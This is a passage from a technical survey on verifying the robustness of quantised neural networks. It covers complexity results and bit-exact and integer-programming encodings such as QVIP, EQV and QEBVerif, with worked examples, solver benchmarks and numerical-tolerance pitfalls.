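Henzinger and colleagues also asked whether bit-exact verification is harder in principle than verification in real arithmetic. Complexity theory measures how the work grows with the length of the input, here the text describing the network and the property. A problem is in the class NP if every yes-answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input length. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most researchers believe its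 hardest problems are outside NP, though nobody has proved this.

Verification means deciding whether some input violates the property. This problem is NP-complete for real-valued ReLU networks and properties made of linear inequalities. An activation pattern can serve as the certificate because fixing it makes the network affine, so linear programming can search for a violating input in polynomial time.

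For quantised networks, Henzinger and colleagues proved that the question is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, if the property is a bit-vector formula. Such a formula combines the network's outputs with bitwise AND, OR and NOT and tests whether the resulting strings are equal. The proof translates a standard PSPACE-complete problem into a question about a network. That problem is to decide whether a statement about true-or-false variables holds when "for all" or "there is" introduces each variable. For example:

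For all a, there is a b such that for all c: (a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c).

This is true because b can always be the opposite of a. The choice of b may depend on a, which comes before it, but not on c. Showing that such a statement is true requires a truth table for each "there is" variable, with an entry for every combination of the "for all" variables before it. With k "for all" variables, a table can have up to 2^k entries.

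The proof makes every neuron 2^k bits wide, where k is the number of "for all" variables, so each bit position can stand for one combination of their values. The example has two such variables and needs four positions.

| Variable | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whole formula | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

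The rows for a and c are fixed patterns that together cover all four combinations of their values. The row for b comes from a free input, and the network copies the input's first two bits into the last two positions, so b cannot vary with c. The specification applies the formula to the rows bit by bit and requires every resulting bit to be 1. Some input meets this requirement exactly when the statement is true. For example, if the formula were "b equals c", b would have to be 0011. The copying prevents this, and the statement with that formula is false.

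With 100 "for all" variables, each neuron is 2^100 bits wide. The network's description only has to include this width as a number, which takes 101 binary digits. A short description can therefore specify a neuron wide enough to hold an exponentially long truth table.

The fixed patterns are too long to write down, so small groups of neurons generate them. The specification makes one neuron hold a string of ones by requiring that its first bit is 1 and that a 1 follows every 1. Shifting this string right by s places and by 2s places, then subtracting the second result from the first, leaves s zeros, then s ones, then only zeros. Adding a shifted copy of this block doubles the pattern, and repeating the step fills the whole width. Each group needs at most 2k + 4 neurons, so the network stays small.

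### Fixed precision and precision given as a number

The proof gives only a lower bound on the difficulty, and it uses a property language richer than most verifiers need. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, separate the two issues. They distinguish three classes of network:

- A rational network has fractions as weights and computes exactly.
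- A quantised network has weights that are already in a finite format, such as 8-bit fixed point.
- A dynamically quantised network has fractions as weights, together with a separate statement of the format in which to run it.

The last class covers a trained network that a developer delivers with a recommended bit width. This width is given only as a binary number, so it can be exponentially larger than the length of the network's description. In an already quantised network, the description includes every weight written out in full, so the width cannot exceed the description's length.

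A property in their study is either linear, meaning a list of linear inequalities that must all hold, or a bit-vector formula.

| Network | Linear property | Bit-vector property |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | NP-complete | Not considered |
| Quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Dynamically quantised, fixed point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Dynamically quantised, floating point with a fixed exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
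| Dynamically quantised, any floating point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP in which the certificate may be exponentially long and the check may take exponential time.

For an already quantised network, the certificate is the violating input. Running the network on it once and evaluating the property takes polynomial time in either language.

Alsmann and colleagues show that polynomial memory is enough for dynamically quantised fixed-point networks. Their procedure reads the inputs and outputs one bit at a time from the least significant end, as in adding long numbers by hand. It stores the current position, the carries, and guesses about the activation pattern and the rounding, which takes little memory even if the numbers are exponentially long. Floating-point addition is harder because it first shifts one number by the difference between the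 two exponents, and the procedure would have to store all the bits in between. If the exponent can have any width, that may be exponentially many bits, and the exact complexity class for this case remains open.

### Is the property language to blame?

Alsmann and colleagues attribute the increase from NP to PSPACE to the richer specification language, not to quantisation. Henzinger and colleagues had concluded nearly the opposite. Their specification language is only NP-complete by itself, so they attributed the additional hardness to the quantised network.

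*More on the Complexity of Quantifier-Free Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoding*, by Fröhlich, Kovásznai and Biere, studies bit-vector formulas in general rather than neural networks. The formulas write bit-vector widths as binary numbers, so the widths can be exponentially large. When the formulas use only bitwise operations and equality, deciding satisfiability is NP-complete. Bits in different positions never interact, so the bit-vectors can be shortened to about the length of the formula without changing whether it is satisfiable. Adding a shift by one place makes the problem PSPACE-complete, and allowing shifts by any constant makes it NEXPTIME-complete.

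In the verification problem, the shift comes from the network, where a neuron that halves its input and rounds down moves every bit one place to the right and discards the last one. The PSPACE result therefore needs the combination of exponentially wide numbers, arithmetic that moves bits between positions, and a property that compares whole strings bit by bit. The problem is in NP if the precision is fixed or the formula has no shifts, and, according to Alsmann and colleagues, also if the properties are linear. They are right that changing the property language lowers the complexity class, but fixing the precision lowers it too, and the rounding contributes to the higher class. Their table shows that bit-vector properties do not raise the class of an already quantised network.

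The result for linear properties and dynamically quantised networks is also less secure than the rest, because its proof assumes that quantising the network takes polynomial time. This assumption fails for some formats the class allows. For example, 1/3 rounded to 2^100 fractional bits is too long to write out.

The work of Fröhlich and colleagues also suggests a stronger lower bound than PSPACE-hardness for the problem in the original proof. Henzinger and colleagues let a neuron shift by any amount written in binary, so a network and a property can together express the logic with arbitrary constant shifts. That would make the problem NEXPTIME-hard, which matches the upper bound they mention. This would be consistent with the PSPACE-completeness in the table, because Alsmann and colleagues write each weight out as a fraction, and a single shift by 2^k places would then need a weight with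 about 2^k digits. One-place shifts are still possible in their encoding and are enough for PSPACE-hardness.

Even when the properties are linear, verification does not stay in NP for every kind of quantised network. In *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025) prove that a verification problem with linear constraints is PSPACE-complete. Their networks take graphs as inputs, so the result does not carry over to classifiers that take a fixed list of pixels.

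### Ordinary robustness queries and solver times

An ordinary robustness query asks for an image within a certain number of grey levels of the original on which a given rival class wins. At 8 bits this query is in NP, because the bit width is constant and both conditions are linear inequalities. In the digit task, a counterexample is a list of 784 bytes, and checking it takes one run of the network. A classifier with ten classes needs nine queries, one for each rival class.

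The PSPACE theorem therefore does not explain why bit-exact verifiers have handled smaller networks than real-valued ones, although Henzinger and colleagues offered it as part of the explanation. All their experiments used 6-bit numbers. They also argue, more convincingly, that a rounded and clamped ReLU consists of many flat pieces, which makes linear programming, the method fast real-valued verifiers rely on, very inefficient.

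Later summaries can obscure the role of width. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) reports that Alsmann and colleagues showed PSPACE-completeness for bit-vector properties in finite-width arithmetic, but does not add that the problem is in NP when precision is fixed. Wurm also shows that the complexity class can be higher for a different question, even in exact arithmetic. Suppose an attacker has trained a network to respond to a hidden trigger, a pattern added to the input. Under standard assumptions, deciding whether some trigger from a finite set works on every input is one level harder than certifying robustness.

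These complexity classes are little guide to how long a solver will take. A class describes the worst case as inputs grow without limit, whereas a user has one network and one image. Queries at radius 1 and radius 4 belong to the same class, yet the same verifier solved all of the radius 1 queries and just over half of the radius 4 queries. Removing the clamp simplification did not change any answer or the complexity class, but it left 230 more images unsolved. Zhang and colleagues later used integer programming to gain roughly another two orders of magnitude in speed.

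Any NP-complete problem can be translated into any other in polynomial time, but the translated problem can be much longer. The known complete methods take exponential time in the worst case, so even a modest increase in length can greatly increase the solving time. Alsmann and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in concluding that verifying quantised networks involves no asymptotic overhead compared with existing real-valued solvers.

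Hardness proofs also rely on artificial networks whose weights encode a logical formula. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, for ReLU networks evaluated exactly, small random changes to the weights do not in general make such networks easy to verify. The proof adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11 to every weight and bias. The safe and unsafe versions of the constructed networks differ by a margin that grows with the number m of clauses in the formula, so the noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). If a sound and complete verifier took polynomial time on average for every starting network, randomised algorithms could solve all NP problems in polynomial time, which most researchers consider very unlikely. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

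### Counting the inputs that change class

A robustness query returns the same result whether one input in the region changes the class or most of them do. Downing, Eiers and colleagues count these inputs in *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, and define robustness as the share of inputs in the region that keep the correct class. In one example, two 8-bit networks detect Parkinson's disease from 22 measurements of a patient's voice. Two of the measurements can each take any of 33 values, which gives 1,089 possible inputs. One network misclassifies 12 of them and the other 273, but an ordinary verifier would report both as "not robust". Over 11 such regions, however, the first network has a lower average robustness than the second (0.904 against 0.954), so a count for one patient is a poor basis for choosing between networks.

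Their tool, VerQ2, goes through the network neuron by neuron and splits the inputs according to whether the rounded sum falls below, within or above the clamp's limits. An SMT solver discards impossible combinations of these cases. For each combination that remains, the solver finds a misclassified input, excludes it and searches again until none remain. The running time therefore grows with the number of misclassified inputs.

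Downing and colleagues ran 160 tests of VerQ2 on small networks, with at most 70 hidden neurons, and input regions too large to check one input at a time in practice. VerQ2 proved full robustness in 114 tests, in an average of 56 seconds. It gave an exact, nonzero count of misclassified inputs in only 5, and in the other 41 it could give only an upper limit on robustness. Such a limit can still be informative. In one region of 3.9 billion inputs, for example, the tool found at least 10,179 misclassifications.

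Approximate counting avoids listing every input, but the methods so far apply to one-bit networks. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) introduced a method that estimates the count with a guaranteed error bound. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, added proofs that a separate, formally verified program can check. Their method fully certified the results of 86% of the counting queries, compared with 4% for the best earlier method. While developing the proof checks, they found and fixed a bug in how their solver handled neurons.

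## Rounding written as integer constraints

Even with their shortened formulas, Henzinger and colleagues left almost half of the digit images undecided at radius 4. Zhang and colleagues also described the network exactly but used a different kind of solver. Their tool, QVIP, writes every rounding and clamp as linear inequalities over integers and passes them to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. This method is usually called integer linear programming, which is MILP without continuous variables.

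### A small network, rounded layer by layer

The running example of Zhang and colleagues has two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and no biases. For the input (0.616, 0.114), the real-valued outputs are about 0.499 and 0.640, so class 2 wins. The quantised version uses 6-bit numbers with a step of 1/16, which turns the inputs into 10 and 2. In units of 1/16, its neurons round these values:

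h₁ = (9x₁ − 20x₂)/16, h₂ = (24x₁ + 17x₂)/16

o₁ = (−12h₁ + 10h₂)/16, o₂ = (13h₁ + 7h₂)/16

(The printed constraints have 12 instead of −12, but only −12 gives the output that the paper reports.)

| Neuron | Real-valued network, in sixteenths | Quantised network before rounding | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden 1 | 3.47 | 3.125 | 3 |
| Hidden 2 | 16.82 | 17.125 | 17 |
| Output 1 | 7.99 | 8.375 | 8 |
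| Output 2 | 10.25 | 9.875 | 10 |

The real-valued margin is 2.26 sixteenths, or 0.141. Rounding the weights, inputs and hidden values reduces it to 1.5 sixteenths. Rounding the outputs then happens to increase it to 2 sixteenths, or 0.125, and the network still predicts class 2.

### Four constraints for one neuron

A 6-bit neuron in this example can output any integer from 0 to 63. QVIP gives each possible output its own Boolean variable, v₀ to v₆₃, which is 1 if the neuron has that output and 0 otherwise. Let z be the value before rounding, y the output and M a very large number. The whole neuron is then

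v₀ + v₁ + … + v₆₃ = 1

y = 0v₀ + 1v₁ + … + 63v₆₃

z < 0.5v₀ + 1.5v₁ + … + 62.5v₆₂ + Mv₆₃

z ≥ −Mv₀ + 0.5v₁ + 1.5v₂ + … + 62.5v₆₃.

Exactly one Boolean is 1, so the terms for the others vanish. If that Boolean is v₃, the output is 3 and the inequalities become 2.5 ≤ z < 3.5. The first hidden neuron has z = 3.125, so v₃ must be 1. The two M terms clamp the output by removing the lower bound on z when v₀ is 1 and the upper bound when v₆₃ is 1. Removing the lower bound also encodes ReLU, since any negative z then gives an output of 0.

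Each output's interval includes its lower end but not its upper end, so every value belongs to exactly one interval. A tie such as 3.5 rounds up to 4.

A neuron needs four constraints at any precision, but the number of Booleans doubles with every extra bit and reaches 1,024 at 10 bits. QVIP removes most of these Booleans by first passing intervals through the quantised network. If each input of the example may vary by 4, then x₁ lies in [6, 14] and x₂ in [0, 6], since inputs cannot be negative. The first hidden neuron's z is at least (54 − 120)/16 = −4.125 and at most 126/16 = 7.875. Its output is therefore between 0 and 8, which leaves 9 Booleans instead of 64. The same calculation leaves 19 for the other hidden neuron and 18 and 15 for the outputs, so the total is 61 instead of 256. If a neuron's bounds mean that it is always off or always at its upper limit, QVIP replaces it with a constant.

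### When another class wins

The remaining constraints ask for an input in the region that receives a different class. Suppose the original class is g, and ties go to the class with the lowest index. A class i that comes before g wins against it if oᵢ ≥ o_g, while a later class needs oᵢ ≥ o_g + 1, which for integers is the same as oᵢ > o_g. With one Boolean uᵢ per rival, the condition is

oᵢ ≥ o_g − M(1 − uᵢ) for i < g

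oᵢ ≥ o_g + 1 − M(1 − uᵢ) for i > g

and at least one uᵢ must be 1. If uᵢ is 0, its inequality always holds and has no effect. A single program therefore covers all the rivals, instead of one query for each.

Zhang and colleagues also add a converse inequality that forces uᵢ to 1 when class i wins. For a later class, this inequality must be non-strict. A strict inequality would leave no permitted value of uᵢ when the two scores are tied, so the program would exclude that input even if a third class scored higher than both.

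The example network is not robust even at radius 1. That region has nine inputs, and the network assigns the three with x₂ = 3 to class 1. The input (9, 3) gives outputs of 10 and 8, and (11, 3) gives 11 and 10. For (10, 3), the outputs before rounding are 9.75 and 9.5. Both round to 10, so the network assigns class 1 only because it comes first. Giacobbe and colleagues counted a tie as keeping the original class, so they would not have treated that input as a counterexample.

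### QVIP against the SMT tool

Zhang and colleagues tested digit classifiers with 858 to 894 neurons, including 784 inputs, so at most 110 neurons do any arithmetic. They first compared QVIP with Henzinger and colleagues' SMT tool on 6-bit networks at radii 1 to 4, with one processor thread per tool and a limit of two hours per image. The solved counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

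| Network | Images | Solved by SMT tool | Solved by QVIP | Total time on images the SMT tool solved: SMT tool, QVIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 64 hidden neurons | 391 | 315 | 391 | 8,555 s, 14 s |
| Digits, 100 hidden neurons | 393 | 108 | 366 | 6,996 s, 57 s |
| Digits, 64 + 32 hidden neurons | 196 | 24 | 122 | 24,142 s, 50 s |
| Clothing, 64 hidden neurons | 264 | 193 | 263 | 9,685 s, 24 s |

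QVIP was about 120 to 630 times faster than the SMT tool on the images that the SMT tool could solve. Gurobi relies on linear programming throughout its search, so these results count against Henzinger and colleagues' expectation that linear programming would handle functions made of many flat pieces badly, at least for networks of this size. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the many if-then-else expressions in the SMT formulas slow the solver down, but they did not test this.

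The second hidden layer made verification much harder. QVIP left 74 of 196 images undecided for the network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, even though that network has fewer hidden neurons than the one with 100. Running Gurobi with 28 threads reduced the number of undecided images to 63.

### Which radii are hard, and the effect of bit width

The difficulty does not simply grow with the radius. Using 28 threads, QVIP solved the following shares of images for the network with two hidden layers.

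| Bits | Radius 2 | Radius 4 | Radius 6 | Radius 10 | Radius 20 | Radius 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 45% | 26% | 33% | 75% | 89% |
| 6 | 96% | 24% | 4% | 10% | 30% | 74% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 74% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Queries are hardest near the largest radius at which the image is still robust. Proofs are easy at much smaller radii because the intervals are narrow, and at much larger radii counterexamples are so common that the solver soon finds one. At radius 6, the 10-bit network took 1.13 seconds per image on average, although each of its neurons can take up to 1,024 values, while the solver could almost never solve the queries for the 6-bit network. The number of Booleans in the unsimplified program therefore predicts solving time poorly.

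Zhang and colleagues also computed the largest robust radius for individual images. Maximising the radius directly with Gurobi worked only for small networks, so they used a binary search, which is valid because a network that is robust at one radius is robust at every smaller one. QVIP checks radius 1, then moves up in steps of 10 until a check fails, and then repeatedly halves the gap between the largest radius that passed and the smallest that failed. If the largest robust radius is 13, it checks 1, 10, 20, 15, 12, 13 and 14.

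The last few checks always test radii close to the final one, where queries are hardest. With a limit of two hours per image, QVIP finished 68 of 100 images for a 6-bit network with 64 hidden neurons and 59 of 100 for the 4-bit version. The average radius was 9 grey levels at 6 bits and 5 at 4 bits. These averages exclude the unfinished images, which may differ between the two networks.

Networks with wider formats were also robust on more images at the same radius. All the digit networks were trained with quantisation in place, and their test accuracy was similar, between 96.8% and 97.6%. The evidence for an effect of bit width is weak, because each combination of layers and bits had only one trained network, and the 6-bit network with 64 hidden neurons came from Henzinger and colleagues. Variation between training runs could explain part of the gap in robustness.

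### Modelling the scheme in PyTorch

QVIP assumes that every step is a power of two and that the integer 0 represents zero. PyTorch and TensorFlow allow any positive scale and an offset, called the zero point. Huang and colleagues built their tool, EQV, for that scheme. With scales s and zero points z for the weights (w), inputs (x) and outputs (y), a neuron first computes

a = z_y + (s_w s_x / s_y) · Σ(w − z_w)(x − z_x) + b.

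It then rounds a to an integer, clips it to the format's range and applies ReLU by taking the larger of the result and z_y. EQV merges the last two steps by raising the clip's lower limit to z_y, much as the TensorFlow Lite layer does.

EQV does not use one Boolean per output value. It describes rounding with a single integer variable q and two inequalities:

q − a ≤ 0.5

a − q ≤ 0.5 − ε.

If a is 3.125, the first inequality allows q up to 3.625 and the second requires q to be at least 2.625 + ε, so q is 3. The small constant ε makes ties round up, as in QVIP. The clip takes a maximum and then a minimum, and each needs two Booleans to record which argument was chosen. An 8-bit neuron therefore needs four Booleans instead of up to 256.

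This encoding differs from the PyTorch scheme in at least one detail, although Huang and colleagues describe it as the first to capture that scheme precisely. PyTorch's rounding function sends ties to the even integer, so 2.5 becomes 2 in PyTorch but 3 in EQV. The bias may also differ. The formula adds it after rescaling, in units of the output step, whereas the TensorFlow Lite layer adds a much finer 32-bit bias before rescaling. The two agree only if b in the formula can be a fraction.

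### Cheap checks before the integer program

EQV runs two faster methods before it calls Gurobi. One is a sound but incomplete analysis in Marabou, an existing verifier for ReLU networks, which bounds every neuron with linear relaxations. Marabou has no clip operation, so EQV builds one from two ReLUs:

m = l + ReLU(q − l), then clip(q) = u − ReLU(u − m).

For a range of 0 to 255 and q = 300, m is 300 and ReLU(255 − 300) is 0, so the result is 255. Giacobbe and colleagues used a similar trick to check capped ReLUs in Reluplex. If Marabou's bounds already prove robustness, EQV stops. Otherwise, it uses the bounds to fix neurons and tighten the integer program.

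The other method is a gradient search for a counterexample. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so EQV rounds as usual when it computes the network's output but treats rounding as the identity function when it computes gradients. Any counterexample the search finds proves that the property being checked does not hold.

Huang and colleagues tested digit classifiers that they quantised with PyTorch's default settings. The largest had two hidden layers of 512 neurons, or 1,818 neurons with the inputs, about twice the size of QVIP's largest. With 30 minutes per image, EQV gave these results, in per cent of images:

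| Hidden layers | Radius 4: robust, attackable, undecided | Radius 8 | Radius 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96, 2, 0 | 89, 9, 0 | 33, 57, 8 |
| 100 + 100 | 95, 2, 3 | 79, 5, 16 | 7, 59, 34 |
| 100 + 100 + 100 | 93, 3, 4 | 45, 6, 49 | 0, 46, 54 |
| 256 + 256 | 90, 2, 8 | 41, 8, 51 | 1, 50, 49 |
| 512 + 512 | 88, 1, 11 | 16, 2, 82 | 0, 22, 78 |
| One convolution, 4 channels | 90, 8, 0 | 64, 33, 1 | 11, 87, 0 |

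Two checks that take little compute, Marabou's bounds and a gradient search, resolved most cases on the larger networks. At radius 4, with five minutes per image, the integer program alone timed out on 97 of 100 images for the network with 512 neurons per layer. Adding the bounds reduced this to 16, and adding the search reduced it to 15. At large radii the bounds are too loose to help. For the network with 100 hidden neurons at radius 16, the integer program timed out 57 times alone, 60 times with the bounds, and 15 times with both the bounds and the search. Running the integer program and the bounds on 20 threads improved results by less than 10%.

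EQV also looks much faster than QVIP in this study. On a network with 100 hidden neurons at radius 4, QVIP timed out on 30 of 100 images and EQV's plain integer program on none. Huang and colleagues warn that this comparison is only for reference, because the two tools ran on networks with different weights and quantisation schemes. The choice of network can evidently affect solving time as much as the choice of encoding, since Zhang and colleagues used QVIP on their own 8-bit network with the same layer sizes and solved all 98 images at that radius in an average of 0.26 seconds.

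### Values on a rounding threshold

Both encodings are mathematically exact, but Gurobi computes in floating point and accepts small violations. By default, a solution may violate a linear constraint by up to 10⁻⁶, and an integer variable may be up to 10⁻⁵ away from a whole number. Gurobi also doesn't support strict inequalities, so a condition such as z < 3.5 has to be written as z + ε ≤ 3.5 for some small positive ε.

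This is manageable in QVIP's example because z is always a multiple of 1/16. The largest possible value below 3.5 is 3.4375, so any ε below 1/16 gives the right answer in exact arithmetic. An ε such as 1/32 is also far larger than the solver's tolerance. But with ε = 10⁻⁷, Gurobi could accept z = 3.5 as rounding to 3.

Arbitrary scales are harder to handle. Huang and colleagues say that a suitable ε can be found from the combined scale factor, because the sum it multiplies is an integer. But some values of the sum may bring the result extremely close to a rounding threshold. For example, if the factor is 0.03333333 and the sum is 75, the result is 2.49999975, which should round to 2. It misses 2.5 by less than the tolerance, so Gurobi may round it to 3.

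A larger ε creates a worse problem. With ε = 10⁻⁴, a value of 2.49995 is too high to round to 2 and too low to round to 3, so the program has no solution for that input. If that input is the only counterexample in the region, the solver finds none, and the verifier marks a false property as proved.

A large M can also cause errors. If M is a million, a Boolean that is 0.00001 instead of 0 loosens its constraint by 10, enough to let a neuron take the wrong output. The interval bounds allow a much smaller M. For the first hidden neuron of the example at radius 4, M = 8 is enough for the upper limit.

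Missing a counterexample is a more serious error than reporting a false one. The verifier can catch a false counterexample by running the quantised network on it once, but it has no such quick check for a missing one, so a verdict of "robust" depends on the solver's arithmetic being correct. Bit-vector solvers avoid both errors because they work on bits, but they take much longer, as shown above.

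One remedy is to let neighbouring rounding intervals overlap by more than the tolerance, so that a value near 2.5 may round to either 2 or 3. No input is then lost at a threshold, but some queries may end without an answer. In *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) let a step function take either neighbouring value exactly at a threshold. They state that their guarantees apply to the mathematical formulation and that numerical drift can occur in practice.

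Binarized networks can avoid the difficulty. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, study networks with weights of −1, 0 or 1 and neurons that output 0 or 1. After the first layer, twice a neuron's weighted sum is always an even integer. They set the switching threshold for this doubled sum at an odd integer, so the two can never be equal and the program needs no ε.

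### Newer solvers for one-bit networks

Kim and Luedtke address the weakness caused by the large M. A solver bounds an integer program by temporarily letting the Booleans take fractional values, and a large M then lets a neuron be partly on with almost no penalty, so the bounds are too loose to rule out much. Kim and Luedtke add inequalities one layer at a time by solving small integer programs that contain no M. These determine, for instance, whether a neuron can switch on at all given what is known about the previous layer. This method could verify larger input changes than earlier integer programs could within the same time limit.

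Other recent work replaces the solver with an Ising machine, which is hardware or software that searches for a low-energy setting of many two-valued variables. Its input is a quadratic function of 0/1 variables with no constraints, known as a QUBO. Every constraint therefore has to become a penalty. For a one-bit neuron y that follows the majority of three inputs, the penalty is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2y − a)²,

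where a is an auxiliary 0/1 variable. If two inputs are 1, the penalty is 0 for y = 1 and a = 0, but at least 1 for y = 0.

Singh, Saeedi and Zhang (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, encoded a ten-class digit network with 1,023 inputs (a 28-by-28 image plus padding) and 7 hidden neurons. The encoding had 2,235 variables and about 1.03 million constraints. The free energy machine, a software method, satisfied all the constraints and found a misclassified image. The network's accuracy was only 66%, and the search could flip up to 128 pixels.

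The tests on physical hardware used a smaller two-class problem with 113 variables and 1,273 constraints. The best sample from D-Wave's quantum annealer satisfied 356 of the constraints. Fujitsu's digital annealer, which is a conventional chip, satisfied all of them in 0.37 seconds, compared with 61 seconds for Gurobi.

Like gradient searches, these methods can find counterexamples but cannot prove robustness. Singh and colleagues give every constraint a weight of 1, and each flipped pixel also adds 1 to the energy. An unchanged image that breaks one constraint can therefore have less energy than a real counterexample with several flipped pixels. Even a guaranteed minimum would not show whether a counterexample exists, although the lowest-energy solutions in their runs did satisfy every constraint.

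Vadlamani, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, accept solutions that break some constraints and run the network on the image in each solution. Their largest problem had 1,066 variables, for a two-class network with 1,023 inputs and 3 hidden neurons. Of 2,000 samples for each class, 438 changed the network's decision for one class and 1,510 for the other. Ordinary simulated annealing, a random search method, produced 1,110 and 484 such samples respectively, so neither method was consistently better. The claimed 178-fold speed-up is a projection from an earlier chip.

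Li and colleagues work with real-valued networks, but their encoding of step functions could also suit rounding. It numbers the steps in binary, so 64 steps need 6 Booleans instead of 64. In one digit classifier, this cut the Booleans from 3,072 to 288 but raised the continuous variables from 112 to 3,184. They built the digit classifier's program for an ordinary solver and used an Ising machine only for a small classifier of iris flowers, whose ReLU version had about 200 to 340 variables.

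In their timings on the iris network, Gurobi solved the ordinary mixed-integer program in about a millisecond, and the Ising machine took 2 to 12 milliseconds on the QUBO. On the QUBO, Gurobi reached its five-second limit at nearly every radius of 0.2 or more. Singh and colleagues also gave Gurobi the QUBO, so the digital annealer's lead in their comparison is not evidence that annealers are faster than ordinary integer programming.

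## Bounding the gap between a network and its quantised copy

The encodings in the last two sections verify a quantised network without using anything already proved about the real-valued one. An alternative is to bound the quantisation error, the difference between the two networks' outputs on the same input, over the whole input region. If this bound is small enough compared with the margin, a robustness proof for the real-valued network carries over to the quantised one. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) introduced the first sound and complete method for bounding this error when both weights and activations are quantised.

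### Subtracting two output ranges

Computing an output range for each network separately and subtracting one from the other gives too wide a range for the gap, because the subtraction treats the two outputs as independent even though both networks receive the same input. The interval for x + (−x) in the first section is too wide for the same reason.

Zhang and colleagues' running example is a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Its 4-bit version stores weights and hidden values in steps of 1/4 and does not round the output.

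| Neuron | Real-valued network | Quantised network, before rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden 1 | 1.2x₁ − 0.2x₂ | 1.25x₁ − 0.25x₂ |
| Hidden 2 | −0.7x₁ + 0.8x₂ | −0.75x₁ + 0.75x₂ |
| Output | 0.3h₁ + 0.7h₂ | 0.25h₁ + 0.75h₂ |

The inputs are integers n from 0 to 15. The real-valued network treats n as n/15 and the quantised one as n/16, so the two already differ slightly at the input.

Suppose the first input is an integer from 6 to 12 and the second an integer from 3 to 9. Analysing the two networks separately gives a range of [0.108, 0.327] for the real-valued output and [0.0625, 0.4375] for the quantised one. Subtracting the first range from the second gives an error range of [−0.264, 0.330]. Running both networks on all 49 inputs gives errors from −0.152 to 0.002, so the computed range is almost four times as wide as the actual one.

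### Differences in a weighted sum

QEBVerif computes an interval for the difference at every neuron, one layer at a time. An earlier tool, ReluDiff, had done this for pairs of networks without rounded activations. Suppose an incoming value is x in the real-valued network and x + d in the quantised one, and its weight is w in the first and w + v in the second. The two products differ by

(w + v)(x + d) − wx = (w + v)d + vx.

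For each incoming value, QEBVerif splits the difference between the quantised and original products into two terms. The first is the error from the previous layer multiplied by the quantised weight, and the second is the new error from rounding the weight. The large common part, wx, cancels before any interval arithmetic. QEBVerif then sums these terms over all incoming values, adds the difference between the biases, and allows half a step in each direction for rounding the result.

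In the example, the input errors lie in [−0.05, −0.025] and [−0.0375, −0.0125], and every weight is off by 0.05 in one direction or the other. The difference then lies in [−0.194, 0.133] at the first hidden neuron and in [−0.204, 0.123] at the second. The first interval is about 0.33 wide, of which 0.25 comes from rounding.

### When one neuron is on and the other is off

The real-valued neuron then applies ReLU, while the quantised one also clamps its value at an upper limit t. Let p be the real-valued pre-activation, q the quantised one after rounding, and e = q − p. If q stays below t, there are four cases, depending on whether each of p and q is positive.

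| Real-valued neuron | Quantised neuron | Difference after activation |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | e |
| Off | Off | 0 |
| Off | On | q, which is between 0 and e |
| On | Off | −p, which is between e and 0 |

In the third case, the real-valued neuron outputs 0 and the quantised one outputs q. Since q = p + e and p is not positive, q is at most e. In the fourth case, the real-valued neuron outputs p and the quantised one outputs 0, so the difference is −p. Since p = q − e and q is not positive, p is at most −e. So, as noted in the first section, ReLU never enlarges an error, even when the two activation patterns differ.

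The bounds often leave more than one case possible. Suppose e lies in [a, b], with a negative and b positive, and that p can be at most P and q at most Q, both positive. All four cases then fit into

[max(a, −P), min(b, Q)].

For the second hidden neuron, P is 0.2 and Q is 0.25, so its interval shrinks from [−0.204, 0.123] to [−0.2, 0.123]. The first hidden neuron is on in both networks for every input in the region, so its interval does not change. One more weighted sum, without rounding, gives an output error in [−0.245, 0.118].

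The upper clamp can make the difference larger, because the real-valued network has no such limit. Here t is 3.75, so if p were 5.1 and q were 5, the pre-activations would differ by only 0.1, but the outputs would be 5.1 and 3.75. QEBVerif therefore distinguishes six situations for the quantised neuron: always at zero, always in range, always at the limit, or able to cross zero, the limit or both. Combined with the three for the real-valued neuron (on, off or unstable), this makes 18 cases.

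One line of the printed algorithm needs a correction. If the real-valued neuron is always on and the quantised one may be off, the lower bound should use the largest possible p, but the line uses the smallest. With p between 0.1 and 0.3, it could give a lower bound of −0.1, although the difference is −0.3 when p = 0.3 and q = 0. The soundness proof correctly uses the whole interval for p.

### The symbolic variant

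Intervals still do not record which inputs two neurons share. The symbolic variant of QEBVerif bounds every neuron in both networks above and below by weighted sums of the inputs. For the real-valued network it uses DeepPoly, an existing method based on linear relaxations. For the quantised network, Zhang and colleagues add or subtract half a step to account for rounding and enclose the upper clamp between two more lines. Subtracting one network's bound from the other's then cancels most of the input terms.

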